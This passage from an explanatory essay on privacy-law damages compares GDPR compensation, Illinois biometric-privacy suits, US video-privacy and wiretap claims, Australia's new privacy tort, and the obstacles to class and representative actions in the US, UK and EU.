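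The Court of Appeal did not decide whether loss of control alone is damage. The officers had dropped that part of their claim after the Supreme Court refused compensation for loss of control alone in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). That ruling applied an earlier British data-protection act, not the GDPR, so British judges have yet to settle the point under current law.

Finally, Equiniti argued that the claims were worth so little that hearing them would be an abuse of the court's time. Warby replied with another judge's remark that refusing to hear a claim for a £50 debt would be "an affront to justice". Courts can deal with small claims through a cheap procedure and can refuse to make the loser pay excessive legal fees. He thought Equiniti's real complaint was about those fees. In an earlier British case, a judge had awarded £250 for "a very modest degree of distress". At that rate, the 432 officers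 would receive £108,000 in total, probably much less than the two sides have spent on lawyers.

### The Supreme Court hearing

Equiniti appealed again, this time to the UK Supreme Court. The question, according to the court's *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited*, is whether claims under the GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018 must meet a threshold of seriousness. The justices heard the case on 7 and 8 October 2026, with contributions from the Information Commissioner and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. They had not published a judgment by 24 November 2026.

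Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims* reports that some lawyers think the case could make mass data-protection claims possible again. *Businesses could face flood of 'trivial' compensation claims over GDPR worries* (Harris-Davison, 2026) describes the fear that companies will face claims for distress without proof of harm. The Court of Appeal's ruling was narrower than that. It let people sue without proving that a stranger had read their data, but they must still prove that they suffered damage, and if they claim for fear, they must show a good reason for it.

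A threshold might therefore change the result for fewer officers than either side expects. Officers with no specific reason to think someone would open the letter are likely to lose anyway. A threshold would matter most to someone who had good reason to worry but worried only a little. It would also mean that British and EU courts applied different rules to almost identical legislation.

### Where this law leaves the wider argument

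Supporters of an injury requirement have partly prevailed in Europe. Courts cannot award compensation just because a company broke the rules, and they leave punishment to regulators. But companies must compensate people even for minor damage. In practice, small awards and the need to examine each person's case protect companies from huge total payouts.

The law now recognizes fear, annoyance and, at least in Germany, loss of control as damage. But it has not adopted the flexible approach that Citron and Solove propose, in which the remedy depends on whether a lawsuit is meant to compensate or deter. The maker of the AI assistant would not owe more compensation under Article 82 for deliberately ignoring the law, even if very few of its users sued.

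The German position would make such liability more predictable, because it would no longer depend on how many users found out or how anxious they were. If all 20 million users of the AI assistant qualified for about €100 each, the total would be €2 billion. But they would qualify only if a court found that they had lost control of chats that may never have left the company.

Article 82 offers little to people who see privacy as a social value, since it covers only damage that a particular claimant has suffered. It does give some help with data spillovers, because it protects "any person" and not only a company's customers. Someone whose illness a friend described to the assistant could claim compensation without having used the assistant themselves. They would still have to find out that their information was in the chats and prove the damage its misuse had caused them.

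## What happens when a law drops proof of damage

Under the GDPR, people have to show some damage beyond the breach itself before a court can compensate them. Several laws outside Europe have dropped that requirement, which lets us compare their results with each side's predictions. Supporters of the requirement expect that dropping it will lead to ruinous total awards, lawsuits over harmless conduct, and companies that stop offering useful products. Opponents expect companies to start obeying rules they would otherwise ignore. Both sides can find evidence in Illinois, which passed a law in 2008 on biometric data, such as fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans.

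### A thumbprint at Six Flags

Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company that wants someone's fingerprint must first tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a written release. The law's damages section, *740 ILCS 14/20*, lets anyone "aggrieved" by a violation sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. Claimants who win can recover their actual losses instead if those are larger, as well as their lawyers' fees.

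The Act does not define "aggrieved", and companies argued that it meant people who had suffered actual harm. The Illinois Supreme Court settled the point in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019). According to the complaint, 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach visited a Six Flags amusement park on a school trip in 2014. His mother had bought him a season pass online, and the park had him scan his thumb to complete it. She learned about the scan when she asked him for the paperwork and he told her that the park did "it all by fingerprint now". The park kept his print even though he never went back.

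His mother sued for him and for other pass holders without alleging any loss. All seven justices held that she did not need to. They pointed out that when Illinois legislators want to require actual damage, they say so, as they did in the state's consumer-fraud law. The legislators had used the word "aggrieved" in a law on the confidentiality of AIDS tests, under which claimants did not have to prove damage. The justices also relied on a 1913 ruling that defined the word as suffering "a denial of some personal or property right".

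This is close to the old rule on trespass, except that it protects a person's thumbprint instead of a field. It also spares courts from having to decide what a loss of control is worth. German courts had to do so and suggested about €100, while Illinois legislators had already set a much higher amount.

### Counting scans at White Castle

Latrina Cothron had worked for the burger chain White Castle since 2004. She had to scan her fingerprint to see her payslips or use a company computer, and another company checked the scan. According to Midpage's *Cothron v. White Castle System*, she alleged that White Castle did not obtain consent until 2018, ten years after the law took effect.

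White Castle argued that her claim arose the first time it scanned her finger under the new law, so she had sued too late. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court disagreed and held that a new claim arises with every scan or transmission. The vote was four to three, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023). Business Law Today's *That’s a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders* reports that the majority thought White Castle had failed to explain how its system could work without collecting the fingerprint each time.

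The rule that saved Cothron's claim also greatly increased the potential damages. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former workers, or about $1.8 million each. A single payment of $1,000 per worker would have totaled $9.5 million. The majority replied that excessive damages were a matter for the legislature. It also thought trial judges had discretion to award a smaller sum that would deter future violations "without destroying defendant's business". This is close to what Citron and Solove propose for lawsuits meant to deter violations.

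Legislators changed the law in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now owes that person at most one award. A similar limit covers repeated disclosures to the same recipient, but an employer that sent fingerprints to two outside companies might still owe more than one award.

The amendment did not say whether it covered lawsuits that had already begun. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the Union Pacific railway had collected his fingerprint about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* that the amendment applies to pending cases. Illinois courts apply changes to remedies in cases already under way, and this amendment limited the damages without changing what companies had to do.

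The claimants objected that the amendment took away companies' financial reason to stop breaking the law. The Seventh Circuit answered that every change in damages affects behaviour, so that effect could not make a change in remedies a change in people's rights. This resolves the legal objection but not the economic one. Once an employer has unlawfully scanned a worker's finger, a thousand more scans may add nothing to what it owes, unless a court takes them as evidence that the employer was reckless and owes $5,000 instead of $1,000.

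State judges do not have to follow a federal court's view of Illinois law, and several had already ruled the other way, according to an article on the legal-news site Mondaq. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that lawyers still expect the decision to lower settlements.

### One award each for 6.5 million people

The amendment limits how many awards each person can receive, but not how many people can claim. Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge let three classes of iPhone users sue Apple over face recognition in its Photos app. The claimants estimate that the classes could include 6.5 million people. Even with one award each, Apple could owe between $6.5 billion and $32.5 billion, according to Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026).

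*Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit has refused to hear an early appeal by Apple. The technology site 9to5Mac points out that the claimants still have to prove that Apple broke the law.

Apple faces a second large Illinois case over its voice assistant, Siri. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026), in *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class*, put the number of Illinois Siri users at 2.6 to 3.9 million during the period at issue. If all of them qualified, even the lower award would cost Apple at least $2.6 billion.

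An employer with a few thousand workers therefore faces much less risk than it did in 2023, but a company with millions of customers can still face an enormous total. Employers are also still being sued. Universal Intermodal, a defendant in *Clay*, has since failed to prevent class treatment, according to Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*.

### What claimants received

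Companies have paid far less than these calculated amounts. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million. In 2022, the railway BNSF lost the first of these cases to reach a jury, and the judge set damages at $228 million. The judge later withdrew that award because damages were discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million. Facebook paid $650 million over a feature that suggested names for the faces in users' photographs.

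| Company | Possible or initial total | Settlement | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Castle | Over $17 billion | $9.4 million | Just under $1,000, before lawyers' fees |
| BNSF | $228 million | $75 million | About $1,600, before lawyers' fees |
| Facebook | At least $6.9 billion | $650 million | Just under $400 for each person who claimed |

White Castle paid almost exactly what one $1,000 award per worker would have cost, so the $17 billion figure was a poor forecast of the payment, though it may have affected the bargaining. Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026), which is critical of the Illinois suits, describes "easy big-money settlements" often worth millions of dollars.

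About 1.6 million people claimed money from Facebook, roughly a fifth of those eligible. They received much more than the few cents that critics of class actions often warn about. But people who had enjoyed the feature received the same amount as people who had found it sinister.

Clearview AI, a face-search company that could not afford a large cash payment, offered its class a stake in its future value instead.

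### What companies changed

In November 2021 Facebook shut down its face-recognition system and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. The company had agreed to the Illinois settlement more than a year earlier, but it was also under pressure from regulators and campaigners, so it is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed.

The first decade of the Illinois law suggests that companies do not always do what a statute requires. If the claimants' accounts are right, Six Flags was scanning thumbs without releases six years after the law passed, and White Castle took ten years to ask for consent. But before *Rosenbach*, a company could hope that only people with a provable loss could sue, and there were few of them, so these examples do not show that fixed damages fail to deter.

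Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it. The attorney general first sued under the law in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, seven years after private claimants in Illinois had sued over the same feature. Texas settled for $1.4 billion, roughly as much per resident as Illinois users had obtained.

Some companies have responded by keeping products out of Illinois. Sony does not sell its robot dog, Aibo, there. Aibo has a camera and learns to recognise the people around it. Its owner could easily sign a release, but the dog would also scan the faces of visitors who had not. Someone worried about data spillovers would say the law protects these visitors, whom the owner's consent does not cover, while a critic would say it has deprived people of a toy that hardly any visitor would have minded.

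These examples come from companies that ended up in court or in the news, so they cannot show how most companies behaved. A rise in lawsuits would not settle the matter either, because it could mean that more companies were breaking the law or only that more lawyers had noticed the chance to sue. A better test would compare how often companies in Illinois and neighbouring states got consent before and after 2019.

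### Video rentals and a sports newsletter

In 1988, Congress applied fixed damages to a different kind of record by passing the Video Privacy Protection Act. The year before, a video-shop clerk had given a reporter a list of 146 films rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. The list revealed little except that Bork liked James Bond and Alfred Hitchcock, according to Mark (2026), in *Does a video store privacy law apply online?*, but the disclosure still alarmed members of Congress.

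The Act forbids a "video tape service provider" to knowingly disclose personal information about its consumers, with exceptions such as consent. Damages are $2,500 per violation, which the lawyer J. Colin Knisely says has contributed to a large number of class actions. Few of them involve video shops; many websites now show videos and also use software that sends Facebook data on what visitors watch.

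Michael Salazar subscribed to a newsletter from 247Sports, a sports-news website owned by Paramount, and watched videos on the site. He says Paramount gave his viewing history to Facebook without his consent. In *Salazar v. Paramount Global*, the Supreme Court must decide whether subscribing to anything from a video provider makes someone a "consumer", or whether the subscription must be for video or similar material. Appeals courts have split two to two on the question, according to *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look* (Kunzelman, 2026).

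At the hearing on 14 October 2026, Justice Elena Kagan told Paramount's lawyer that companies could avoid liability simply by getting consent or by no longer selling people's private information. Justice Samuel Alito asked Salazar's lawyer why so many lower-court judges had rejected his reading of the statute. The lawyer blamed their reluctance to believe that Congress "actually meant what it said". The Court had not ruled by the end of October.

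Business groups see the case as a chance to end a misuse of the law. In a brief described in RILA's *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026), retailers complain of "abusive" class actions over routine videos that help customers shop. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that a broad reading of the law would seriously restrict targeted advertising, which it considers good for both buyers and sellers (WLF's *Salazar v. Paramount* (2026)). On the other side, EPIC, a privacy group, points out in *SCOTUS to Hear Case Over Proper Scope of the Video Privacy Protection* (2026) that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law.

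The word "consumer" separates serious cases from trivial ones poorly. Under the narrow reading, Salazar would lose even if the videos had revealed an illness. Under the broad reading, someone who had signed up for a free newsletter might collect $2,500 because Facebook learned of an interest in basketball. Because Congress removed the need to prove loss, companies now try to limit claims through the law's definitions, much as White Castle tried to do with the time limit and Six Flags with the word "aggrieved".

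### California's wiretap law

California's 1967 wiretapping law provides $5,000 per violation without proof of actual damage. Claimants use it against ordinary websites, arguing that a chat window or tracking program lets another company listen to a visitor's communications. Popa made a similar argument under Pennsylvania's law and lost in federal court for lack of a concrete injury, but that federal requirement does not apply in California state courts.

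In October 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, complained that the law was very hard to apply to the internet and urged California's legislators to rewrite it. This is a problem for deterrence as well as fairness. A company that wants to scan fingerprints in Illinois knows that it needs a written release, but a shop that adds a chat window to its website may not know whether it is breaking a law written for telephones. Large fixed sums make sense when the rule is clear and compliance is cheap, because a company that ignores such a rule has little excuse. When judges disagree about the rule, the same sums mostly punish companies for guessing wrong.

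### Australia's conditions

Australia has removed proof of damage but kept other limits. Its new tort of serious invasion of privacy came into force on 10 June 2025. According to the law firm Astris Law, claimants must show that:

- the defendant invaded their privacy;
- they had a reasonable expectation of privacy;
- the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly;
- the invasion was serious;
- the public interest in their privacy outweighs any competing public interest.

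The statute does not set a sum for each violation, so a judge must assess every award. The law firm Bennett & Philp gives the maximum as A$478,550, or the upper limit for defamation damages. Most awards would probably be much lower. In 2024, before the statute took effect, a court in Victoria awarded A$30,000 for an invasion of privacy under judge-made law, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Victorian Court Recognises Invasion of Privacy as Actionable Right*.

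The first published judgment on the new tort came in October 2025. A New South Wales judge granted an urgent temporary order in a case about an alleged "campaign of extortion" and wedding photographs posted online, according to Thomson Geer's *Privacy law in action* (2025). The restaurateur Maurice Terzini is also suing the broadcaster Nine and his former wife, saying that she gave a journalist private information about him. The lawyers Mooney, Austin and Ferrali think his case could be the first substantial test of the tort.

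Both disputes resemble the gossip that worried Warren and Brandeis more than the routine use of customer data. The requirement of intention or recklessness would exclude most careless data breaches and also mistakes such as Equiniti's misaddressed pension statements. It would probably not protect the AI assistant's maker, which chose to train on private chats. But the users would have to show that the invasion was serious, so a court might still have to consider what each user had told the assistant, as it would under *Popa*.

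### Choosing how to count and when to stop

On this evidence, fixed damages have both deterred violations and created excessive liability. They gave people with no financial loss a reason to sue, and their cases enforced rules that companies had neglected for years. They also exposed companies to totals that nobody, including the Illinois Supreme Court, thought the legislature had intended. Legislators could have avoided much of this excess by changing details of the laws, without bringing back proof of damage. The upper limit in the third rule below comes from the Truth in Lending Act.

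| Rule | White Castle, 9,500 workers | Apple Photos, 6.5 million users |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per person | $47.5 million | $32.5 billion |
| $1,000 per person | $9.5 million | $6.5 billion |
| Total capped at $1 million | $1 million, or $105 each | $1 million, or 15 cents each |

Paying per person instead of per scan is easy to defend because the number of scans depends on how often a worker clocks in or checks a payslip, which is a poor measure of how badly the employer behaved. But the change gives an employer less reason to stop once it has broken the law. Legislators could address this by adding an award for each year that a violation continues.

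A flat cap is too lenient on large companies, since $1 million is a trivial sum for Apple. A cap based on revenue, like the one on GDPR fines, would protect a small company from bankruptcy and still be significant for a large one. Leaving the amount to a judge can achieve the same thing, as in the BNSF case, but then neither side knows in advance how much a violation will cost.

Fault requirements, by contrast, concern the company's conduct. In Illinois, damages are five times as high for a reckless violation as for a negligent one, while compensation under the GDPR doesn't depend on this distinction. Australia goes further and doesn't hold negligent defendants liable at all. That would be too lenient for data breaches, which usually result from carelessness, but it suits rules that companies can easily misunderstand.

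Legislators can also give companies time to correct a breach. California's consumer privacy law, which is separate from its wiretapping law, originally set damages of $100 to $750 per person for certain data breaches. A customer must give the company 30 days' notice before claiming them, and a company that cures the problem in that time does not have to pay. A cure period would stop many lawsuits over a missing form, but it would also let a company ignore the law until it received its first notice, as White Castle could have done for ten years without paying anything. Some breaches also have no cure, since a company cannot retrieve a file that thieves have already copied.

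## How many small privacy claims can be brought together

A fixed sum for each violation gives a small claim some value, but seldom enough to cover the cost of suing alone. Suppose a company misuses the data of 100,000 people. Each of them could win $100 but would have to spend $1,000 on lawyers and evidence to prove what the misuse did to them, so it would not make sense for any of them to sue individually.

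Joining the claims spreads only the costs that members share. Suppose 100,000 people each claim $100, and a trial on whether the company broke the law costs $1 million, however many people it covers. If the violation is itself the injury, that trial decides every claim, and each person in effect pays $10 to win $100. If each member must also prove a personal harm, at a cost of $1,000 each, the group spends $101 million to win $10 million.

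In general, let *n* be the number of people suing, *a* the award each can win, *c* the cost of individual proof per person, and *F* the cost of the shared trial. Suing together pays only if *n*(*a* − *c*) is greater than *F*. If nobody needs individual proof, the group in this example breaks even at 10,000 members. If individual proof costs $50 per person, the group needs 20,000 members to break even. If it costs more than $100, the group loses money at any size, and each new member adds to the loss.

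Judges can sometimes make individual claims cheaper to prove. In Germany, for example, a court that follows the guideline of about €100 for loss of control mainly needs to know whether a person's data were in the leak. Another method is to try a few lead cases and use the results to settle the rest. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *To Equiniti and beyond* (2025), expects this method to become more common in Britain because handling thousands of data claims one by one is "disproportionately complex and expensive".

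### Predominance and *Lewis v. Magnite*

In US federal courts, a judge must certify a class before one lawsuit can bind all its members. If the class wants damages, the questions common to its members must outweigh those that must be answered for each member, a requirement called predominance. Standing is one of the questions to be weighed, because *TransUnion* requires every member who recovers damages to have a concrete injury. Under *Popa*, the injury from online tracking must resemble one that the old privacy torts covered.

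*Lewis v. Magnite* shows how these rules combine. Magnite runs a platform for selling advertising space on websites. When someone opens a participating page, Magnite may store a cookie containing a "Khaos ID", a string of characters specific to that browser on that device. During the automated auction for the advertising space, Magnite can match the ID with other companies' identifiers so that an advertiser can target that visitor. The claimants argued that the cookie was an unlawful "pen register", originally a device for recording the numbers a telephone dials. They also alleged that Magnite identified people and sold their information. Bloomberg Law's *Magnite Stuck With ‘Surreptitious’ Web Data Collection Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a judge let most of the claims go ahead in December 2025.

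On 20 July 2026 the court refused to certify any of the three classes the claimants had proposed. One covered Californians with the cookie on their devices. The others covered people in California and nationwide from whom Magnite had collected identifying information. The court accepted that the members shared one question, whether the cookie was a pen register. But it found four issues that would need individual answers, as Baker Donelson's *CIPA Class Certification Denied* explains:

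- **Membership.** Whether Magnite had set a cookie depended on the browser, its settings and the page. One person could have several IDs, and people who shared a device could have the same one.
- **Consent.** Visitors had used many websites, with different privacy policies and cookie banners.
- **Standing.** The claimants had no method for showing a concrete harm to everyone, and no evidence that Magnite had collected names, phone numbers or email addresses.
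- **Damages.** They said Magnite's records would reveal how many people it had tracked, but offered no expert method for counting them.

Magnite could not find the lead claimant's data until he had located the ID on his own browser, with a paid expert's help, and given it to the company. Baker Donelson, a law firm that defends companies, calls this a "pseudonymity paradox" because the practice that the claimants object to also prevents them from forming a class. A company that cannot link its records to names gives people some protection, but it also makes it harder for them to sue, because a court cannot easily tell whom the company tracked.

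A broader definition of harm would have removed only some of these obstacles. If the violation itself had counted as the injury, standing would not have varied from person to person, and California's fixed damages could have set the amount of compensation. The claimants would still have needed a way to identify the class members and show which of them had consented.

Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026) describes the decision as one of the first to apply *Popa* at class certification rather than to dismiss a case at the outset. This matters to companies because many privacy suits survive an early motion to dismiss. The decision does not bind other courts, and the claimants can still sue individually, though few people would pay an expert to search their browser.

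### Capital One's applicants and other divided classes

A month earlier, another federal court in California had refused to certify classes of people who applied for credit cards on Capital One's website. The applicants alleged that tracking tools from Meta, Google and Adobe had sent out details of their applications, jobs and bank accounts. This information was far more sensitive than anything Popa could point to, but certification failed for similar reasons. According to TCPAWorld's *Another Pixel Class Action Fails* (2026), what the tools sent depended on each person's browser settings and behaviour on the site, and applicants had seen different notices. The court had already found that one of the claimants representing the class had standing and another did not, so it could hardly assume that everyone else was in the same position.

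California drivers are trying to avoid this problem in a case against Meta over information collected from the state Department of Motor Vehicles website. They argue that the collection was invasive even if the information was not embarrassing or sensitive, according to Law360's *Meta's Data Collection From DMV Is Invasive, Calif. Drivers Say*. If a court accepts this, it could decide standing without asking what each driver looked up.

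A data-breach case in San Jose shows how the type of damages can affect whether people can sue together. In September 2025 a federal judge certified several groups of claimants for nominal damages, which are token sums, but not for other kinds. In July 2026 the judge refused to add the cost of identity protection for people whose Social Security numbers had leaked, according to Mealey's *Motion To Modify Class Certification Denied In Data Breach Class Action* (2026).

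### Classes with uninjured members

Most large groups include someone who suffered no harm. *TransUnion* did not settle whether a court must exclude such people before it certifies a class or can wait until damages are paid. The Supreme Court agreed to consider a related question in *Labcorp v. Davis*, a suit by blind patients who could not use the check-in kiosks at a medical-testing company. Labcorp said that the class included people who had never wanted to use a kiosk. In June 2025 the Court dismissed the case without deciding whether a damages class may include uninjured members. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented and would have held that it cannot.

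The Ninth Circuit is more flexible. In *Olean*, a price-fixing case, an expert for the companies said that the claimants' statistical model could not show any effect on 28% of the class's purchases. The court still allowed the class because evidence common to all its members could resolve the dispute. In *Magnite*, by contrast, the court would have had to examine each person's browsing to find out who was injured. Whether a class may include many possibly uninjured members is still contested. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the Ninth Circuit to forbid such classes in a case against Bayer, but a divided panel upheld the class in April 2026.

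Kavanaugh's rule would hurt privacy class actions most if harm meant distress, because a lawyer would have to ask everyone affected whether they minded and leave out those who did not. If harm means the violation itself, the rule would exclude almost nobody, because everyone whose data the company misused is injured.

### A broken promise to 98 million people

*Rodriguez v. Google* reached a jury as a class action. Users said that Google kept collecting data about what they did in other companies' apps, such as Uber and Instagram, after they turned off a Google account setting called Web & App Activity. The suit began in July 2020 and covered about 98 million people and 174 million devices, according to RTTNews.

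On 3 September 2025 a San Francisco jury found Google liable for invasion of privacy and intrusion upon seclusion and awarded $425.7 million. The jury did not find Google liable under a California law on computer access, and it refused punitive damages, as Mondaq reports. Both successful claims required jurors to find that users had a reasonable expectation of privacy and that Google's conduct was highly offensive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026).

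These are the same kind of questions that divided the class in *Magnite*, but Google had told its users it would not collect the data. In January 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to break up the class. The class claimed that collecting data after promising not to was offensive in itself, which he called "perfectly susceptible to collective proof", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Stuck With $425.7 Million Verdict in Privacy-Switch Case* (2026). A user who had opened a taxi app and one who had opened a shopping app could both complain about the same promise.

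Google later tried to rely on *Popa*, arguing that collecting data without names attached could not be highly offensive. Seeborg replied that nobody had accused Microsoft of misleading people, according to Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026). The distinction is sensible, but it gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that buries a vague warning in its terms may be safer from a class action than one that offers a clear privacy setting and then ignores it.

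The sums look very different when divided among the members:

| Amount | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimants' lawyers asked the jury for | $31 billion | About $316 |
| Google's profits that they later asked the judge to award | $2.36 billion | About $24 |
| What the jury awarded | $425.7 million | About $4.34 |
| What remains after lawyers' fees | $278.9 million | About $2.85 |

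The fees of $146.8 million are about a third of the award. Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M* reports that the judge called that share "extraordinary" but justified. Google would have paid nothing in this case if lawyers had not been willing to work for years for the chance of such a fee. But $2.85 is unlikely to change how anyone feels about losing their privacy, so the award makes more sense as a deterrent than as compensation.

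Seeborg also refused to order Google to hand over profits or stop collecting the data. He thought an award of profits was possible in principle, but the claimants had not proved how much Google had earned from the misconduct. Legal Newsline reports that he let the collection continue because he saw the case as one about deception and thought Google's updated notice to users was enough. That follows from the view of privacy as individual choice, since users who know what the switch does can decide whether to keep using the apps. A more accurate notice does not help someone who objects to one company knowing so much about so many people.

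The verdict is not final. Seeborg rejected another challenge to it in late August 2026, and Google appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026).

### The uniform sum in *Lloyd v Google*

English law has no general class action. People can join a group action, in which a court manages similar claims together, but each person has to sign up. If a claim is worth a few hundred pounds, it can easily cost a solicitor more than that to check whether the person qualifies and advise them. Few eligible people sign up anyway. The UK Supreme Court cites a data leak at the supermarket chain Morrisons, where fewer than 10,000 of about 100,000 affected employees joined the claim, and a case on overpriced football shirts, where 130 people joined out of at least 1.2 million.

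Richard Lloyd tried to avoid this problem with a much older procedure, under which one person can represent everyone with "the same interest" in a claim. In 1722, a court let the treasurer and manager of a brass-works sue on behalf of its 800 owners because naming them all would have been impractical. Lloyd wanted to represent about four million iPhone users in England and Wales. Apple's Safari browser blocked most advertising cookies by default, but Google had allegedly used a workaround to place its own for several months in 2011 and 2012. These cookies could record which sites a person visited, for how long, and which advertisements they saw.

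Lloyd accepted that he could not use the procedure if a court had to assess each user's compensation separately. He therefore argued that every user had lost control of their data, that this loss counted as damage even without distress or financial loss, and that everyone could receive the same sum for it. He left out anything that might make one user's claim larger than another's and relied on what his lawyers called an "irreducible minimum harm". They suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total.

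Mr Justice Warby, who later wrote the Court of Appeal's judgment on the misaddressed pension letters, refused to let the case go ahead. The Court of Appeal overturned his decision, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously restored it in *Lloyd v Google LLC* (2021). The first of Lord Leggatt's two reasons was that "damage" in the Data Protection Act 1998 meant financial loss or distress caused by the unlawful use of data, not the unlawful use itself.

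Second, even if loss of control did count, a court would still need to know what Google had done with each person's data. The law firm JHA lists the relevant facts as the amount and kind of data, how long Google collected it, and how Google used it. These facts differed from user to user. Lloyd had set aside all individual facts, so each class member's claim was only as strong as that of the least affected member. That person might have received a cookie and little else, so a fair sum for everyone could be zero.

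The second reason may still apply even if a British court one day accepts loss of control as damage under the GDPR, because the court would still have to ask what each person had lost. Monckton Chambers (2021) suggests that a claim might succeed if the data were the same for everyone, for example because an app collected them when it was downloaded. An AI assistant's 20 million users would struggle to meet this condition because they had all typed different things, even though the company used all their chats in the same way.

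Leggatt left another route open. Lloyd could have asked only for a declaration that Google had broken the law, and users could then have claimed compensation individually. Lloyd had not proposed this, "doubtless" because a declaration would have produced no money to repay Therium, the company financing his case. Even with a declaration, the four million users would have faced the same problem as the people with $100 claims that cost $1,000 to prove.

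American users sued over the same workaround in 2012. In August 2026, a judge refused to certify their class because they had no reliable way to identify who had received the cookies, according to Mayer Brown (2026), which represented Google. By then Google had paid $17 million to settle other American consumer claims and a $22.5 million penalty to the Federal Trade Commission, which did not have to identify individual users to obtain it.

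### Hospital records in *Prismall v Google*

After *Lloyd*, claimants turned to misuse of private information, another English claim, because it lets people win compensation for loss of control without proving distress. Andrew Prismall sued Google and its AI company DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million patients. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind their records during the development of Streams, an app that alerts doctors to kidney injuries.

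The Court of Appeal rejected the Prismall claim in December 2024, even though medical records are among the most sensitive data people have. In this tort, a claimant needs a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the misuse must reach a threshold of seriousness. Prismall, like Lloyd, had left out individual circumstances so that everyone in the group would have the same interest. The court therefore had to consider a patient whose record contained very little, or who had already spoken publicly about the treatment, and it could not say that every such patient would win. A patient with a record of HIV treatment had a much stronger claim, but could not rely on that record within this group.

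Prismall might have avoided this by representing only patients with a particular kind of diagnosis. But his lawyers would then have had to identify those patients, and the smaller group would have been less attractive to anyone funding the case.

Competition law shows that Parliament could solve this problem. In competition cases, a tribunal can allow an opt-out claim and award a total sum if the class as a whole has lost money, without calculating what each member lost. In 2009 the government rejected a similar system for all fields, and competition is still the only field that has one. The academic Liza Lovdahl Gormsen has used the competition system to sue Meta on behalf of about 45 million British Facebook users, arguing that the company abused its dominant position by imposing unfair terms on their data. But this approach treats the harm as users giving up too much data in exchange for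 the service, and it leaves out people whose privacy concerns have nothing to do with market power.

### Organisations that sue in the European Union

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to act for them, including by claiming compensation where national law allows it. Member states can also let organisations sue without anyone's authorisation, but not for compensation. In 2022 the CJEU held that a German consumer federation could bring such a case to stop a practice by Meta without identifying a particular person whose rights the company had violated, which makes this power well suited to collective harm.

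The Representative Actions Directive, which EU countries had to apply from June 2023, covers consumer law more widely, including breaches of the GDPR. It lets approved organisations seek an order to stop a practice without the consumers' authorisation or proof that anyone suffered a loss. They can also seek redress, such as compensation. Each country can decide whether consumers must opt in to a claim for redress or are included unless they opt out, but people living in another country must always opt in. The directive does not create a new right to damages, so a country with an opt-out system still has to decide whether loss of control is damage and whether everyone lost the same amount.

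The Netherlands already had an opt-out system. Since 2020, a foundation there has been able to claim damages for everyone in a defined group if it satisfies a court that it represents them properly. Older cases could end only in a declaration, so when an Amsterdam court ruled in one of them in March 2023 that Facebook had unlawfully used Dutch users' data for advertising over about ten years, it could not award them money.

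In 2020, The Privacy Collective, a foundation with a commercial funder, brought the first major privacy claim under the newer law. It sued Oracle and Salesforce over tracking that allegedly covered most Dutch internet users. A court rejected the claim in 2021, partly because clicking a support button on the foundation's website did not show that people backed it. An appeal court reversed that decision in June 2024. By then the parties had argued for almost four years about whether the foundation could sue. In the United States, Oracle agreed to pay $115 million over its data collection, to be shared equally among people who claim. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s $115 Million Deal Affirmed After Ad Tech Arm Shuttered* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit upheld the settlement in February 2026.

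Dutch opt-out claims may also conflict with Article 80, because members who do nothing have not authorised anyone to seek compensation for them. In 2025 a Rotterdam court hearing a claim against Amazon asked the CJEU about this. A strict reading of Article 80 would move European compensation claims back towards opt-in groups, which few people join.

### Settlements that pay charities

An opt-out class can include people who have never heard of the case, but paying them can be difficult. Google faced a suit for storing people's locations after they had switched off the Location History setting. The class covered about 247.7 million people, or three-quarters of the US population. Google agreed to change its conduct and pay $62 million, or 25 cents per person before costs. In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Google Location History Litigation* (2026), two of three judges approved a plan that gave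 class members no money. The lawyers received $18.6 million, and 21 organisations working on privacy shared $42.64 million.

American lawyers call this *cy pres*, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Three class members objected. They expected only 1.5% of the class to file claims, which would give each claimant up to $17 before costs. After lawyers' fees and up to $8.2 million for administration, each would receive about $9. The majority replied that paying only those who filed claims would leave out 98.5% of the class, and that nobody had proposed a reliable way to check whether claimants belonged to it.

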